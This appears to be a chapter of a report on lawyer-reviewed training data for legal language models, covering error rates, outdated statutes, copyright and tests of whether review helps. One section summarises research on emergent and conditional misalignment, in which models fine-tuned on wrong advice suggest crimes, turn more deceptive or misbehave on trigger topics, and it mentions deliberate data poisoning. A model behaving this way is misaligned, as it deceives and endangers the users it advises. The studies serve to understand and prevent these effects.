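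A drafting model might similarly tend to recommend settling disputes, or to favour landlords when the law is unclear. No single answer would be wrong, since both sides have an argument. The developer can check for this by counting which side the answers favour across a few hundred contested items. Having an unrelated model answer the same questions would show whether the lean comes from the law or from the drafting model.

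### Wrong advice and broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad example can make a model behave badly on different subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 with insecure computer code and called it emergent misalignment. Researchers have since found the same effect with legal data.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including law (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). For each question, it wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set and then gave it 44 prompts that had mostly nothing to do with the field. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank. Training on wrong legal advice also caused broad misbehaviour, while training on correct advice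 did not. Subtle errors did slightly more harm on average than obvious ones.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to the characters a model learns to imitate from its original training text. Training can make 6,000 wrong answers more probable by strengthening a character who gives bad advice, and that character also behaves badly in other ways. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity linked to toxic characters, and could increase or reduce the misbehaviour by changing that pattern.

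Those training sets contained only wrong answers, unlike any set a lawyer has reviewed. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, varied the share of wrong answers in training data, including legal data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 items and used a language model to judge its answers to 100 new legal questions and to unrelated prompts.

| Share of wrong legal answers | Poor or dangerous legal answers, of 100: obvious errors | Subtle errors | Harmful answers to unrelated prompts: obvious errors | Subtle errors |
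|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 85 | 29.7% | 46.5% |
| 75% | 41 | 10 | 2.3% | 0% |
| 50% | 8 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 0% | 0% |

Broad misbehaviour appeared only when at least three quarters of the legal training answers were wrong. This conflicts with the paper's conclusion that 10% wrong data causes a dramatic drop in safety. The judge did rate only nine legal answers excellent from each model trained on 10% wrong data, compared with 78 from the original model. However, the team did not fine-tune a model on correct answers alone, so this drop may come from the style of the training answers rather than the errors.

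The results in the column for subtle errors also look suspiciously good. The model judge rated no answers as poor, even though half the law in the training dataset was subtly wrong. GPT-4o may have relied on its earlier training, or the judge may have missed subtle errors, as model judges often do. The paper also prints identical misbehaviour figures for finance and health, which looks like a copying mistake.

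Other models are often less susceptible. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, and only two, both very large, consistently became misaligned. In most cases where misalignment appeared, stopping training early avoided it and kept at least 90% of what the training had taught. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained six small models on bad advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary conversation, and only one showed clear misalignment.

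### What this implies for a 2% error rate

No experiment on legal data has tested less than 10% wrong answers, so the effect of 2% has to be estimated from other fields. The closest test is in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which mixed wrong medical answers into general training data and tested whether the models would contradict their own beliefs under pressure. With 1% wrong answers, a Qwen model's honesty score was 25% lower than before fine-tuning, and a Llama model's was 8% lower. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also reports that training data with 1–5% bad samples in mathematics, code or medicine was enough to make models substantially less honest.

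These results are worrying but uneven. On a second test, 2% wrong answers raised the Qwen model's rate of deceptive responses from 18.9% to 22.8%. The published percentages fit a test of 180 prompts, so the difference would be seven responses. The Llama model was less deceptive with 5% wrong answers than with none, and became clearly more deceptive only at around 30%.

In nearly all these experiments, the errors were also deliberate. The errors that survive a lawyer's review are more likely to be honest mistakes, such as a miscounted deadline in one item and a missing exception in another. If Wang and colleagues' explanation is right, scattered mistakes like these are unlikely to make a model adopt a harmful character. A 2% error rate in legal data after review therefore probably won't cause broad misbehaviour, although nobody has tested this directly.

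Errors are a greater concern when they cluster on one rule. In a dataset of 10,000 items, a 2% error rate means 200 wrong answers. If 90 of those are about when the 14-day deadline starts, and the dataset has only 120 items on that rule, three quarters of those items are wrong. The model will probably learn the wrong rule, even though 98% of the answers in the dataset are correct.

Standard safety tests may not reveal a problem confined to one topic. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on data in which 20% of the examples were insecure code. The model misbehaved less than 0.4% of the time on ordinary questions, but 22.3% of the time when the prompt asked for answers in a code-like format. Further training on 10,000 good examples did not fully remove this effect. With a different dataset, in which only the fish recipes were poisonous, the model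 misbehaved when questions mentioned fishing or the sea. A legal model trained on bad eviction data could likewise pass a general test and fail on eviction, so the developer should also test it on questions close to the known errors.

Wrong items also differ in how much they affect a model. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, trained a model on wrong career advice, after which about 45% of its responses to a set of test prompts were misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the examples made little difference. Removing the fifth with the most estimated influence lowered the rate to about 40%, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. A filter that scored how harmful each example looked only partly identified the influential ones, and the most influential examples differed from one model to another, so a lawyer can't be expected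 to pick them out by reading.

People may also corrupt training data on purpose. Wang and colleagues note that earlier research changed models' behaviour with much smaller shares of bad data than their own mixtures contained, so a developer should know where every item came from.

For honest mistakes, the most useful step is to calculate an audit's error rate separately for every topic or provision with enough items. An average error rate of 2% needs no special action if the rate is 2% everywhere. But if the rate is 75% on one deadline and almost zero elsewhere, the developer should withdraw all 120 items on that deadline until a specialist has checked them.

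## Keeping reviewed data current, documented and lawful to use

A correct item can become wrong a month after a lawyer approves it if the law changes. Until the end of 2024, a tenant in Germany could object to a landlord's notice of termination only in writing, with a handwritten signature. Since 1 January 2025, section 574b of the Civil Code has required only "text form", meaning a readable, storable statement that names its sender, so an email is enough. An item on this rule approved in autumn 2024 may now teach a model to tell tenants that a valid emailed objection is void.

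The old rule still applies to earlier objections. If a tenant emailed her objection in December 2024 and the dispute is still in court, the answer for her is "no". The question "Can I object by email?" had one answer when the lawyer approved it, but the answer now depends on when the tenant objected.

Errors of this kind can soon outnumber the ones that reviewers missed. Suppose an answer relies on $k$ provisions, and each year there is a chance $a$ that the legislature changes any one of them in a way that alters the answer. After $t$ years, the chance that the item is out of date is

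$$1 - (1-a)^{kt}$$

If each item relies on three provisions, and each provision has a 2% chance of being amended in a given year, 5.9% of items become outdated in the first year and 16.6% within three years. By comparison, a single review left 2.2% of items wrong in the earlier cost example. The 2% rate is only an illustration, and real amendments come in bursts, so one reform of tenancy law could make half the items on a topic outdated without affecting the rest of the dataset.

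### A test made from amendments

Prior and colleagues built their German test set, which lost more than half its drafts in review, from changes like this one. Germany has no official public database of past versions of its statutes that a program can read, so they took dated versions of six laws from buzer.de, a private website. For most questions, a program picked a section at random, and Gemini checked whether an amendment had changed something of substance, such as a right, a deadline or an amount. Gemini then wrote a story set on a date that makes the choice of version decisive. The 312 accepted questions are of three kinds:

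- **Law newer than the model (115 questions):** the amendment took effect after the tested models' training data ended. In the tenancy item, the tenant receives notice on 10 February 2025 and objects by email ten days later.
- **Older law, one provision (113):** a police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. This was unlawful then, but an amendment that August removed the need to ask.
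- **Older law, several provisions (84):** an auditor's negligence in March 2020 costs a company €1.2 million. The company can recover only €1 million, although the present cap of €1.5 million would cover the whole loss.

(The published translation of the blood-sample item calls 3 March 2017 a Tuesday, but it was a Friday. Nothing depends on the weekday here. In a question about a deadline that falls on a weekend, the same slip could change the answer, and a program can check every weekday in a dataset within seconds.)

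The models answered under several conditions. In one, they could not look anything up. In another, they could search the web or received search results. In the date-limited condition, a program extracted the relevant date from the question and hid every version of the law not in force on that date. The model named the applicable statute, chose sections from its table of contents, and received their full text. The table shows the percentage of questions with a fully correct outcome, as scored by another model.

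| Model | Questions | No lookup | Web search | Date-limited retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | Newer law | 40 | 47 | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Newer law | 24 | 63 | 83 |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | Older law, one provision | 50 | 47 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | Older law, several | 43 | 39 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Older law, one provision | 35 | 64 | 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Older law, several | 26 | 64 | 79 |
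| DeepSeek v3.2 | Older law, one provision | 37 | 40 | 44 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | Older law, several | 27 | 30 | 45 |

A second method, which found sections by similarity of meaning within the same date limit, came within about six points of the last column in every row. Prior and colleagues removed only the date limit for a subset of questions and report a substantial drop in accuracy, but they give no figure.

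Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so 40% and 24% are worse than guessing. That makes sense if the models were applying the old rule, because the questions were designed so that the old rule gives the wrong answer. However, the conditions without lookup were somewhat unfair, because the prompt told models to rely only on the legal texts supplied, when there were none, and to refuse if they had too little information. Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused 22 of its 115 questions, but it got only 28 of the other 93 right.

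Web search helped less reliably. It did much better on questions set after October 2014 than on earlier ones, probably because search engines tend to return the current text of a statute. A reviewer who uses an ordinary web search to check an item about the law in 2017 could also end up relying on the current text instead of the 2017 version.

These were general models, so the scores don't measure the harm from fine-tuning on expired items. They do suggest that it would be risky to have a model with date-limited retrieval rewrite every outdated answer without a lawyer's review. On newer law, the outcomes were right 83% of the time, but the reasoning was fully correct in only about half the answers, and that reasoning would also go into the training data.

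### Finding the items an amendment affects

A developer who stored only questions and answers has to read everything again after each reform. A few extra fields avoid this:

1. For each item, store every provision the answer relies on, the version the reviewer read, and the date in the facts that decides which version applies.
2. Build an index that lists the items linked to each provision.
3. At fixed intervals, compare the stored versions with the current law and list the provisions that have changed.
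4. Flag the linked items and keep them out of new training runs until somebody has decided what to do with them.
5. Have a lawyer compare the two versions and confirm, correct, re-date or retire each item.
6. Record the decision, the reviewer and the date, and keep the item's previous wording.

The links must include definitions. The answer about email depends mainly on section 574b, but also on section 126b, which defines text form. If the legislature tightened that definition, the item would be wrong even though section 574b had not changed. The review record should already list the authorities that the reviewer opened, and that list supplies most of these links without extra work.

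The date field also has to hold the right date when a story contains several. If the landlord's notice arrived on 20 December 2024 and the tenant objected by email on 5 January 2025, a program that picks the first date in the text will choose the wrong version of the law, because the published answer to the tenancy item applies the law in force when the tenant objected. Other amendments have transitional rules that may keep an old contract under the old law for years, so an amendment's start date doesn't always determine which version applies.

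The next table applies the procedure to five invented items linked to section 574b.

| Item before the amendment | Position since 1 January 2025 | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| "Can I object to my landlord's notice by email?" No. | Wrong for an objection made today | Correct the answer and review it again |
| "I emailed my objection on 20 November 2024. Was it valid?" No. | Still right | Confirm, and add that the rule has since changed |
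| "My landlord rejected my emailed objection. Was he right?" Yes. | Depends on when the tenant sent it | Re-date: add the date to the question, or have the answer ask for it |
| "What form does section 574b require?" Written form. | Wrong, and adds little to the first item | Retire |
| A question about the deadline for objecting | The amendment did not change this rule | Confirm, with a new review date |

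A model can sort the changes into cosmetic and substantive before a lawyer sees them, but it may make mistakes. Gemini passed some purely editorial changes as substantive, which was one of the main reasons Prior and colleagues' experts rejected drafts. Marking a substantive change as cosmetic would be worse for upkeep, because the outdated item would stay in the dataset with a new date on it. The experts saw only the changes that Gemini had passed, so the project didn't measure how often it made that mistake. A lawyer should read a sample of the changes marked cosmetic.

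When the legislature limits an existing rule by adding a new section, the index also can't identify the items that rely on that rule, because no item cites the new section yet. Someone has to check which existing topics each reform affects. Court decisions need similar monitoring, using alerts from a citator.

Removing every answer that cites an amended statute is cheaper than updating it, because it requires no new legal work. Prior and colleagues describe GerLayQA, a German dataset of about 21,000 real questions with lawyers' answers from 2004 to 2023. Its developers filtered out every question-answer pair that cited a statute amended since. This removes expired answers, but it also removes the topics on which the law has recently changed, where clients may be most likely to find outdated advice elsewhere.

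### Why the model keeps the old answer

Even after the developer corrects every item about section 574b, a model trained on the old items will keep generating advice that tenants should post a signed letter, because editing the file doesn't change the parameters that fine-tuning has already adjusted. The developer also can't just delete the part of the model that came from one item, because each training step changes a great many parameters and later steps change them again.

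The most thorough repair is to go back to the base model and repeat the fine-tuning with the corrected dataset. Even that may not be enough, since the base model may have learned the old rule from general text. Further training on the corrected items alone costs less but can erase the old rule, which courts still apply to facts that predate the change. Prior and colleagues describe LexTempus, a system designed to avoid this. It leaves the main model unchanged and adds a small trained component whenever the legal texts have shifted enough, so the components for earlier law remain available. It still can't adapt to a new statute until the statute appears in its training data. Instead of retraining, the developer can supply the current provision with each question, as the next section discusses.

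The developer can test whichever repair it chooses with two questions about the same emailed objection, sent on 20 December 2024 in one and on 20 January 2025 in the other. The correct answer is "no" for the December email and "yes" for the January one. If the model answers "yes" to both, the repair has corrected the January answer but made the December answer wrong.

Copies of the dataset are harder to correct. A correction to the Lawyer LLaMA data, for example, would not have changed the models that other developers had already trained on it. A version number and a public list of changed items at least let those developers check whether they trained on a bad item.

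### What "reviewed by lawyers" leaves out

A maintained dataset still needs a description that an outsider can assess. The table lists seven things the description should include and scores two projects on each, with 1 for clearly stated, ½ for partly stated and 0 for missing. The projects are the German test set and DeliLaw, the Chinese counselling system from the first section, whose data was for training.

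| The record should state | Prior and colleagues | DeliLaw |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' qualifications and jurisdictions | 1: two senior law students and one fully qualified lawyer, on German law | ½: "professional lawyers" and "legal experts", on Chinese law |
| Share of items that reviewers read | 1: all 697 drafts | ½: clear for some components only |
| Instructions | ½: main reasons for rejection | 0 |
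| Acceptance and edit rates | ½: acceptance only | 0 |
| Agreement between reviewers | 0 | 0 |
| Audit results | 0 | 0 |
| Date of review and of the law applied | ½: dates for the law, none for the review | 0 |
| Total, out of 7 | 3½ | 1 |

The scores measure only documentation, so DeliLaw's lawyers may have done excellent work. The kappas that Prior and colleagues published get no points in the fifth row because they compare an expert with a model. Prior and colleagues also don't report how many of the three experts read each draft. "Evaluated by legal experts" could mean that all three read every draft, or that the two students split the drafts and the lawyer read only the hard cases.

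The edit rate deserves its own figure, because reviewers who kept 90% of the drafts may have rewritten half of those or changed none.

A usable record can be short. For the invented tenancy dataset from Arden, it might read: "Four lawyers admitted in Arden, all with tenancy practices, read every draft between March and May 2026, two to a draft. They kept 50% unchanged, edited 30% and rejected 20%. Both reviewers wanted to keep 74% of the drafts, both wanted to reject 14%, and they disagreed on 12%. A fifth lawyer then checked a random 300 accepted items and found four legal errors. Answers state the law on 1 March 2026. The review instructions are attached." A reader can calculate that kappa was about 0.62 and that roughly 0.4% to 3.4% of the accepted items contain an error the fifth lawyer would notice.

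### The Ross case

The record should also name the source of the legal text, because careful human work doesn't remove another company's rights in it. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built a search tool that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions. According to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025), Ross asked Thomson Reuters for a licence to train on Westlaw content. Thomson Reuters refused, so Ross bought training data from another company, LegalEase Solutions.

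LegalEase wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, labelled "great", "good", "topical" or "irrelevant". Its drafters based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries by Westlaw's editors of the points of law in an opinion. The "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

The main dispute in the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware was whether the memo questions copied the headnotes or came from the judicial opinions, which are not copyrighted. The judge examined 2,830 headnotes and found that, for 2,243 of them, the question was so similar to the headnote and so different from the opinion that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying.

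On 29 September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the judgment for Thomson Reuters in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026). The court held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that using them to build a direct competitor was not fair use, the American exception that permits some unlicensed copying. Ross had argued that it used the headnotes only in training and never showed them to users. The court called this use "minimally transformative at best", as quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026).

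Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) describes the ruling as the first of its kind by an American appeals court. Its reach is uncertain for several reasons:

- Ross's tool only returned passages from existing opinions, while the models in this field write new text. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed this difference, and that copyright lawyers expect an early test of its reasoning in cases about generative AI.
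- On appeal, Ross did not contest that LegalEase had copied headnotes or that it was answerable for the copying. Another developer might contest both.
- The decision binds only federal courts in the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands.
- The case may continue. Faisal (2026), in *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court*, reports that the Third Circuit refused a rehearing on 2 December and that Ross plans to ask the Supreme Court to review the ruling.

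Opinion on the ruling is divided. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, published Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026). Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied merger, the doctrine that copyright doesn't protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. This objection matters for legal data because there are few accurate ways to state a narrow holding in one sentence.

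A developer can lower the risk without predicting the outcome. Editorial text can enter a dataset when somebody pastes headnotes or a commentary into the drafting prompt, or when a reviewing lawyer checks an answer in a commercial database and copies the editor's summary into the correction. Review instructions should require lawyers to work from the statute or opinion itself, and each item should list the text they used. A licence to search a database doesn't necessarily include permission to train on it.

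### Terms of use and the EU's rules on data quality

The drafting model's provider may also restrict what customers do with its output. OpenAI's terms of use, for example, have barred using output to develop models that compete with its own. It is open to interpretation whether a small model for tenancy law competes with ChatGPT, and the developer should settle the question before paying for 10,000 drafts. Licences for openly available models vary. DeepSeek released its R1 model in 2025 on terms that expressly allow people to train other models on its output. Because terms change, the developer should save the version in force on the day of drafting and record which model drafted each item. If a provider later objects, the developer can find the drafts its model produced in the same way as it finds items linked to an amended statute.

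In the European Union, some legal models will also fall under the data rules of the AI Act. Article 10 requires training, validation and test data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the intended purpose. It also covers how the developer collects, labels, cleans and updates the data. The Act allows some errors, but a developer that hasn't audited its data will find it hard to show that they were unavoidable.

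The Act's high-risk list includes systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. Dealing with law is not enough to put a chatbot that advises tenants on the list. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems on the list and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A developer who starts with a tool for tenants and later offers it to a court would need to document a review that may have finished years before. The accepted items alone would not show how many drafts the lawyers had rejected or how often they had disagreed.

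## Whether expert review makes the trained model more reliable

Developers pay for lawyer review because they expect the trained model to give better answers. Nobody appears to have published a direct test of this with legal data. Such a test could work as follows:

1. A drafting model writes 10,000 items.
2. Lawyers review all of them and keep 8,000, some with edits.
3. The developer makes a second set by drawing 8,000 of the original drafts at random, without the lawyers' edits.
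4. The developer fine-tunes the same base model on each set with the same settings, and repeats each run a few times to see how much the results vary by chance.
5. Lawyers who don't know which model wrote which answer score both models on new questions.

The sets need to be the same size because a model can improve just from having more examples. Their topics should match too, because review can change the mix of topics, as described earlier, and the scores would then reflect both that change and the corrections. A third set of 8,000, chosen by a model filter, would show whether lawyer review improves the model more than cheap software does.

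The test also needs enough questions. Suppose only the model trained on reviewed items is right on 10% of questions, and only the other model is right on 5%. The developer then needs about 470 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Several of the studies below used 100 or fewer. Some questions should have missing facts or involve unsettled law. *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a test of American legal research, uses only questions with objective answers, which leaves out client counselling and judgement under uncertainty, where a lawyer's corrections may matter most.

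Some projects already have the material for this experiment. The students and professor who worked for Wang and colleagues discarded 1,086 of 12,564 pairs of criminal cases. The researchers could train one model on the remaining 11,478 pairs and another on 11,478 pairs drawn at random from the original set, which would include about 990 of the discarded ones.

### Changing only the errors

In the closest controlled test in law, described earlier, Ouyang and colleagues varied the share of wrong answers in GPT-4o's legal training data. They planted the errors, so the test measures how errors affect a model but not how many of them lawyers would have caught. This table shows how many of the 100 test answers the model judge rated good or excellent.

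| Share of wrong training answers | Obvious errors | Subtle errors |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8 | 15 |
| 75% | 56 | 87 |
| 50% | 82 | 98 |
| 25% | 94 | 98 |
| 10% | 95 | 99 |

Cutting the share of wrong answers in the training data from 25% to 10% gave the model only one more good answer in 100, for either kind of error. Nearly all the improvement came from reducing that share to below 50%, and few developers would start with drafts that bad. GPT-4o got all 100 right by the same standard before any fine-tuning, which fits the earlier suggestion that it relied on what it already knew. A developer who wants to teach a model unfamiliar law can't rely on the model's existing knowledge.

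It is also plausible that the judge missed errors. In their report on Thomson Reuters' model, Chen and colleagues compared automatic scoring methods with the judgement of four legal experts. When a model gave each answer a single overall score, the correlation with the experts was only 0.35. It rose to 0.78 when the model checked whether the answer covered the required points in a reference answer and whether the reference supported each claim in the answer. Ouyang and colleagues used a single grade. Even strong recent judges make mistakes. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) tests how well models evaluate legal answers, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored nearly 87 points.

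Outside law, *khammoon* (2026) comes closer to the ideal design by comparing training on the same data before and after correction. The data trains software that divides Thai text into its smallest meaningful units, and a language model supplied the original labels. Two rounds of correction raised the trained model's F1, a score that counts both missed and false boundaries, from 0.9772 to 0.9955, closing about four fifths of the gap to a perfect score. However, the model trained on uncorrected labels reached 0.9971 after further training on human-labelled examples alone, so good data at the end of training made up for the earlier errors.

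*Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) found that removing wrong synthetic examples or replacing them with correct ones had minimal impact on the trained model. The benefit of correction therefore varies greatly between tasks, and neither resembles advising a client.

### InternLM-Law's second training stage

The most striking improvement in law after training on corrected drafts comes from an older project. *InternLM-Law* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a Chinese model with seven billion parameters, trained in two stages. The first stage used about a million legal items along with general data. The second used 20,000 selected items: 10,000 statute texts, 6,000 legal consultations and 4,000 other legal tasks.

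The team made the consultations from real questions with short human answers. Three annotators with a legal background expanded the questions and added relevant law. GPT-4 then wrote a detailed response from this material, and the team checked its logic and citations by hand and corrected the mistakes. The paper doesn't report how many responses needed correcting.

To measure the effect, the team had GPT-4 compare the model's answers to 100 questions with GPT-4's own answers. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and the team discarded verdicts that changed with the order. The team also used LawBench, the Chinese test described earlier.

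| Measure | First stage only | Both stages | All data mixed in one stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4, overall | 7.5% | 46.7% | Not given |
| Win rate, consultations | 10.0% | 87.5% | Not given |
| Win rate, case analysis | 12.5% | 32.5% | Not given |
| Win rate, legal reasoning | 0% | 20.0% | Not given |
| LawBench, knowledge | 55.7 | 63.7 | 55.6 |
| LawBench, average | 68.1 | 67.7 | 67.9 |

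The win rate rose with corrected data, but this could reflect either better legal advice or closer imitation of GPT-4's style. GPT-4 judged the answers, and the gain was largest on consultations, for which it had also written the training answers.

The corrected consultations probably didn't cause the gain in knowledge. LawBench measures knowledge with two tasks, one of which is to recite an article of law given its number. Half of the second-stage items trained the model to recite laws, so it could have improved on this task without any corrected consultations. The model's average over all 20 LawBench tasks fell slightly.

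The last column of the table gives a further reason for doubt. When the team mixed the same 20,000 items into the first stage, the LawBench scores did not improve, and Fei and colleagues report no effect on the answers to open questions either. The corrected items may have been too small a share of the much larger dataset to have an effect. Having lawyers correct some of the data did not guarantee a better model, and it mattered a great deal when the model was trained on that data.

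The team could have isolated the effect of correction by repeating the second stage of training with GPT-4's uncorrected responses. It had already paid for those responses, and the second stage's data was only about 2% of the size of the first stage's legal data, so the extra run would have cost relatively little.

### Lawyer LLaMA's expert answers

Huang and colleagues claimed that a few hundred expert-written examples are more useful for training than tens of thousands from ChatGPT. They trained one model on 850 expert explanations of exam questions, another on 42,000 explanations by ChatGPT, and a third on 6,000 explanations that ChatGPT wrote after seeing the correct answer. Three annotators with legal backgrounds ranked the models' responses to 37 questions about marriage, and the model trained on expert explanations did best overall.

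The experts wrote their explanations from scratch, so this result is better evidence for having experts write them than for having experts review drafts. It also dates from 2023, when about a quarter of ChatGPT's explanations reached the wrong conclusion. Experts would have less of an advantage over a drafting model that makes fewer mistakes.

A second test in the same paper is more relevant to expert review because it compared equal numbers of more and less accurate drafts. The team trained one model on the 6,000 explanations that ChatGPT wrote with the correct answer in its prompt, and another on 6,000 that it wrote without the answer. Annotators preferred the first model in 40.5% of comparisons and the second in 28.4%, and called the rest a draw.

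Those percentages are consistent with 74 judgements, with 30 favouring the first model, 21 favouring the second and 23 draws. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 21 would still happen about one time in four. The questions in the two sets also differed. A program used fixed rules to turn multiple-choice questions into ordinary ones for the less accurate set, and more than two thirds of the results read unnaturally. ChatGPT did the conversion for the more accurate set, so better questions may explain part of the difference.

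Huang and colleagues also found that training on the 42,000 less accurate explanations produced a better model than training on the 6,000 more accurate ones. This evidence is weak because it comes from only 37 questions on one topic, but it is a reason not to let strict review shrink a dataset too far. If reviewers reject most drafts on a topic, the developer should replace the rejected drafts before training.

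### Why accurate training data did not give accurate citations

In the project by Hu and colleagues that produced LegalHalBench, software rather than lawyers corrected the training data. GPT-4-turbo first answered 12,149 questions from a public dataset. For each statute the model cited, software found the most similar real one, and GPT-4-turbo then revised its answer to fit the real text. For another 3,883 items, the team started from a real provision and had GPT-4-turbo write both the question and the answer.

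In the audit described earlier, three lawyers marked fewer than 4% of 100 items as low quality. Yet the best model trained on this data got only 38.4% of its cited statutes fully right.

| Model | Cited statutes fully accurate | Truthfulness of legal claims, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM4-Chat-9B before training | 6.5% | 8.52 |
| After fine-tuning | 26.9% | 8.77 |
| After fine-tuning and preference training | 38.4% | 9.08 |
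| GPT-4o | 16.0% | 9.30 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.8% | 8.88 |

The first measure counts a statute as accurate only if the model gets its name, number and wording right. By the paper's definition, the response must contain the provision's full wording, so a correct paraphrase fails, and so does a quotation of only the relevant sentence. A majority of three lawyers agreed with the measure on 98 of 100 sampled answers, so it seems to identify misquoted statutes well. But it counts statutes rather than answers, and a model can do badly on it while giving sound advice. GPT-4o-mini got almost none of its statutes fully right, although a model judge rated its legal claims more truthful than those of the fine-tuned model in the second row.

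The main difficulty is that the models had to recite law from memory. If a model gets each token right 99% of the time, it will reproduce a 100-token provision correctly only about 37% of the time ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$). A correct training answer contains the right wording, but the model may not memorise it, and training on unfamiliar facts can even make a model more likely to invent facts, as explained in an earlier section.

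The training method also mattered. In preference training, the team paired each corrected answer $y_w$ with the model's own answer $y_l$ to the same question $x$, and minimised

$$L = h(y_l)\,\frac{-\log p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|} - \log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $h(y_l)$ is the rate of false statutes in the model's own answer, $|y_w|$ is the length of the corrected answer, and $p_{\text{old}}$ is the model from the previous round. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the comparison counts. The first term teaches the model to reproduce the corrected answer, with more weight when its own answer had a higher rate of false statutes. The second term makes the corrected answer more likely relative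 to the model's own. After each round, the team dropped the questions that the model now answered well.

A simpler form of preference training on the same data reached 28.7%, and the full method reached only 27.4% with another base model, Qwen2-7B, though the training answers were of the same quality in each case. Hu and colleagues did not train a model on GPT-4-turbo's uncorrected answers, so their results can't show how much the corrections contributed.

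### Automatic filters in place of lawyers

Bashir and colleagues improved two open models on German law without having lawyers correct the training data. They compared two ways of generating the data. In the simple method, GPT-4 turned a passage of law into questions and answers with a single prompt. The other method produced questions at four levels of difficulty, then used a model to remove questions the statute couldn't answer, answers the statute didn't support, and near-duplicates.

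Under section 857 of the German Civil Code, possession passes to the heir. The simple method produced a question about which provision governs the inheritance of possession. In a question from the harder levels, a tenant dies and an acquaintance takes valuables from the locked flat before the heir can get there. The model has to work out whether the heir already possessed the valuables when the acquaintance took them.

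The table shows the results for Gemma 3, a model with 12 billion parameters, as percentages of correct answers. GPT-4.1 graded the open questions.

| Test | Before training | Simple method | Graded and filtered | GPT-5, minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Code, open questions | 36.8 | 46.6 | 76.4 | 74.7 |
| Civil Code, multiple choice | 67.0 | 67.1 | 75.1 | 78.8 |
| Legal web documents, open questions | 38.7 | 41.8 | 54.5 | 77.2 |
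| Legal web documents, multiple choice | 66.8 | 66.9 | 71.2 | 72.0 |

The other model, Llama 3.1, also did better on all four tests after training on the graded and filtered set. Training on the simple set lowered its score on open questions about web documents from 43.0% to 35.4%, so synthetic data can make a model worse.

Bashir and colleagues filtered only the graded set, so they couldn't separate the effect of filtering from the effect of better questions. The filter rejected mostly easy questions, where repeated paraphrases were most common. That suggests more of the gain came from the variety of the questions than from removing legal errors.

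The size of the gain is also uncertain. On the Civil Code, Gemma gained almost 40 points when GPT-4.1 graded its answers but only eight on multiple choice, which needs no AI grader. Gemma could not have learned the sections used in the test from the training data, which did not include them. It may have become better at applying law it had already learned, or at writing answers in a form that GPT-4.1 scored highly. Its lead of 1.7 points over GPT-5 on 715 open questions is small enough to be due to chance.

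The paper presents synthetic data as an alternative to manual annotation, but it includes no comparison with a model trained on lawyer-reviewed data. The results show that automatically filtered data can help a model considerably. Lawyer review might have improved the model further by finding exceptions that the filter couldn't detect because it had access only to the statute text used to write each question.

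### Looking up reviewed answers instead of training on them

A developer can also use reviewed answers without fine-tuning. It can store them in a searchable library, find the ones closest to a client's question, and put them in a general model's prompt along with the current law. When a statute changes, the developer only has to correct the stored answer, which avoids the retraining described in the previous section. The developer can also show users which reviewed answer the model relied on and when a lawyer approved it.

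None of these studies tested a library of reviewed answers, but several tested letting the model look up statutes. With lookup, Lawyer LLaMA's responses contained far fewer invented statute articles. Models were also much more accurate on German law when given the version of the statute in force on the relevant date.

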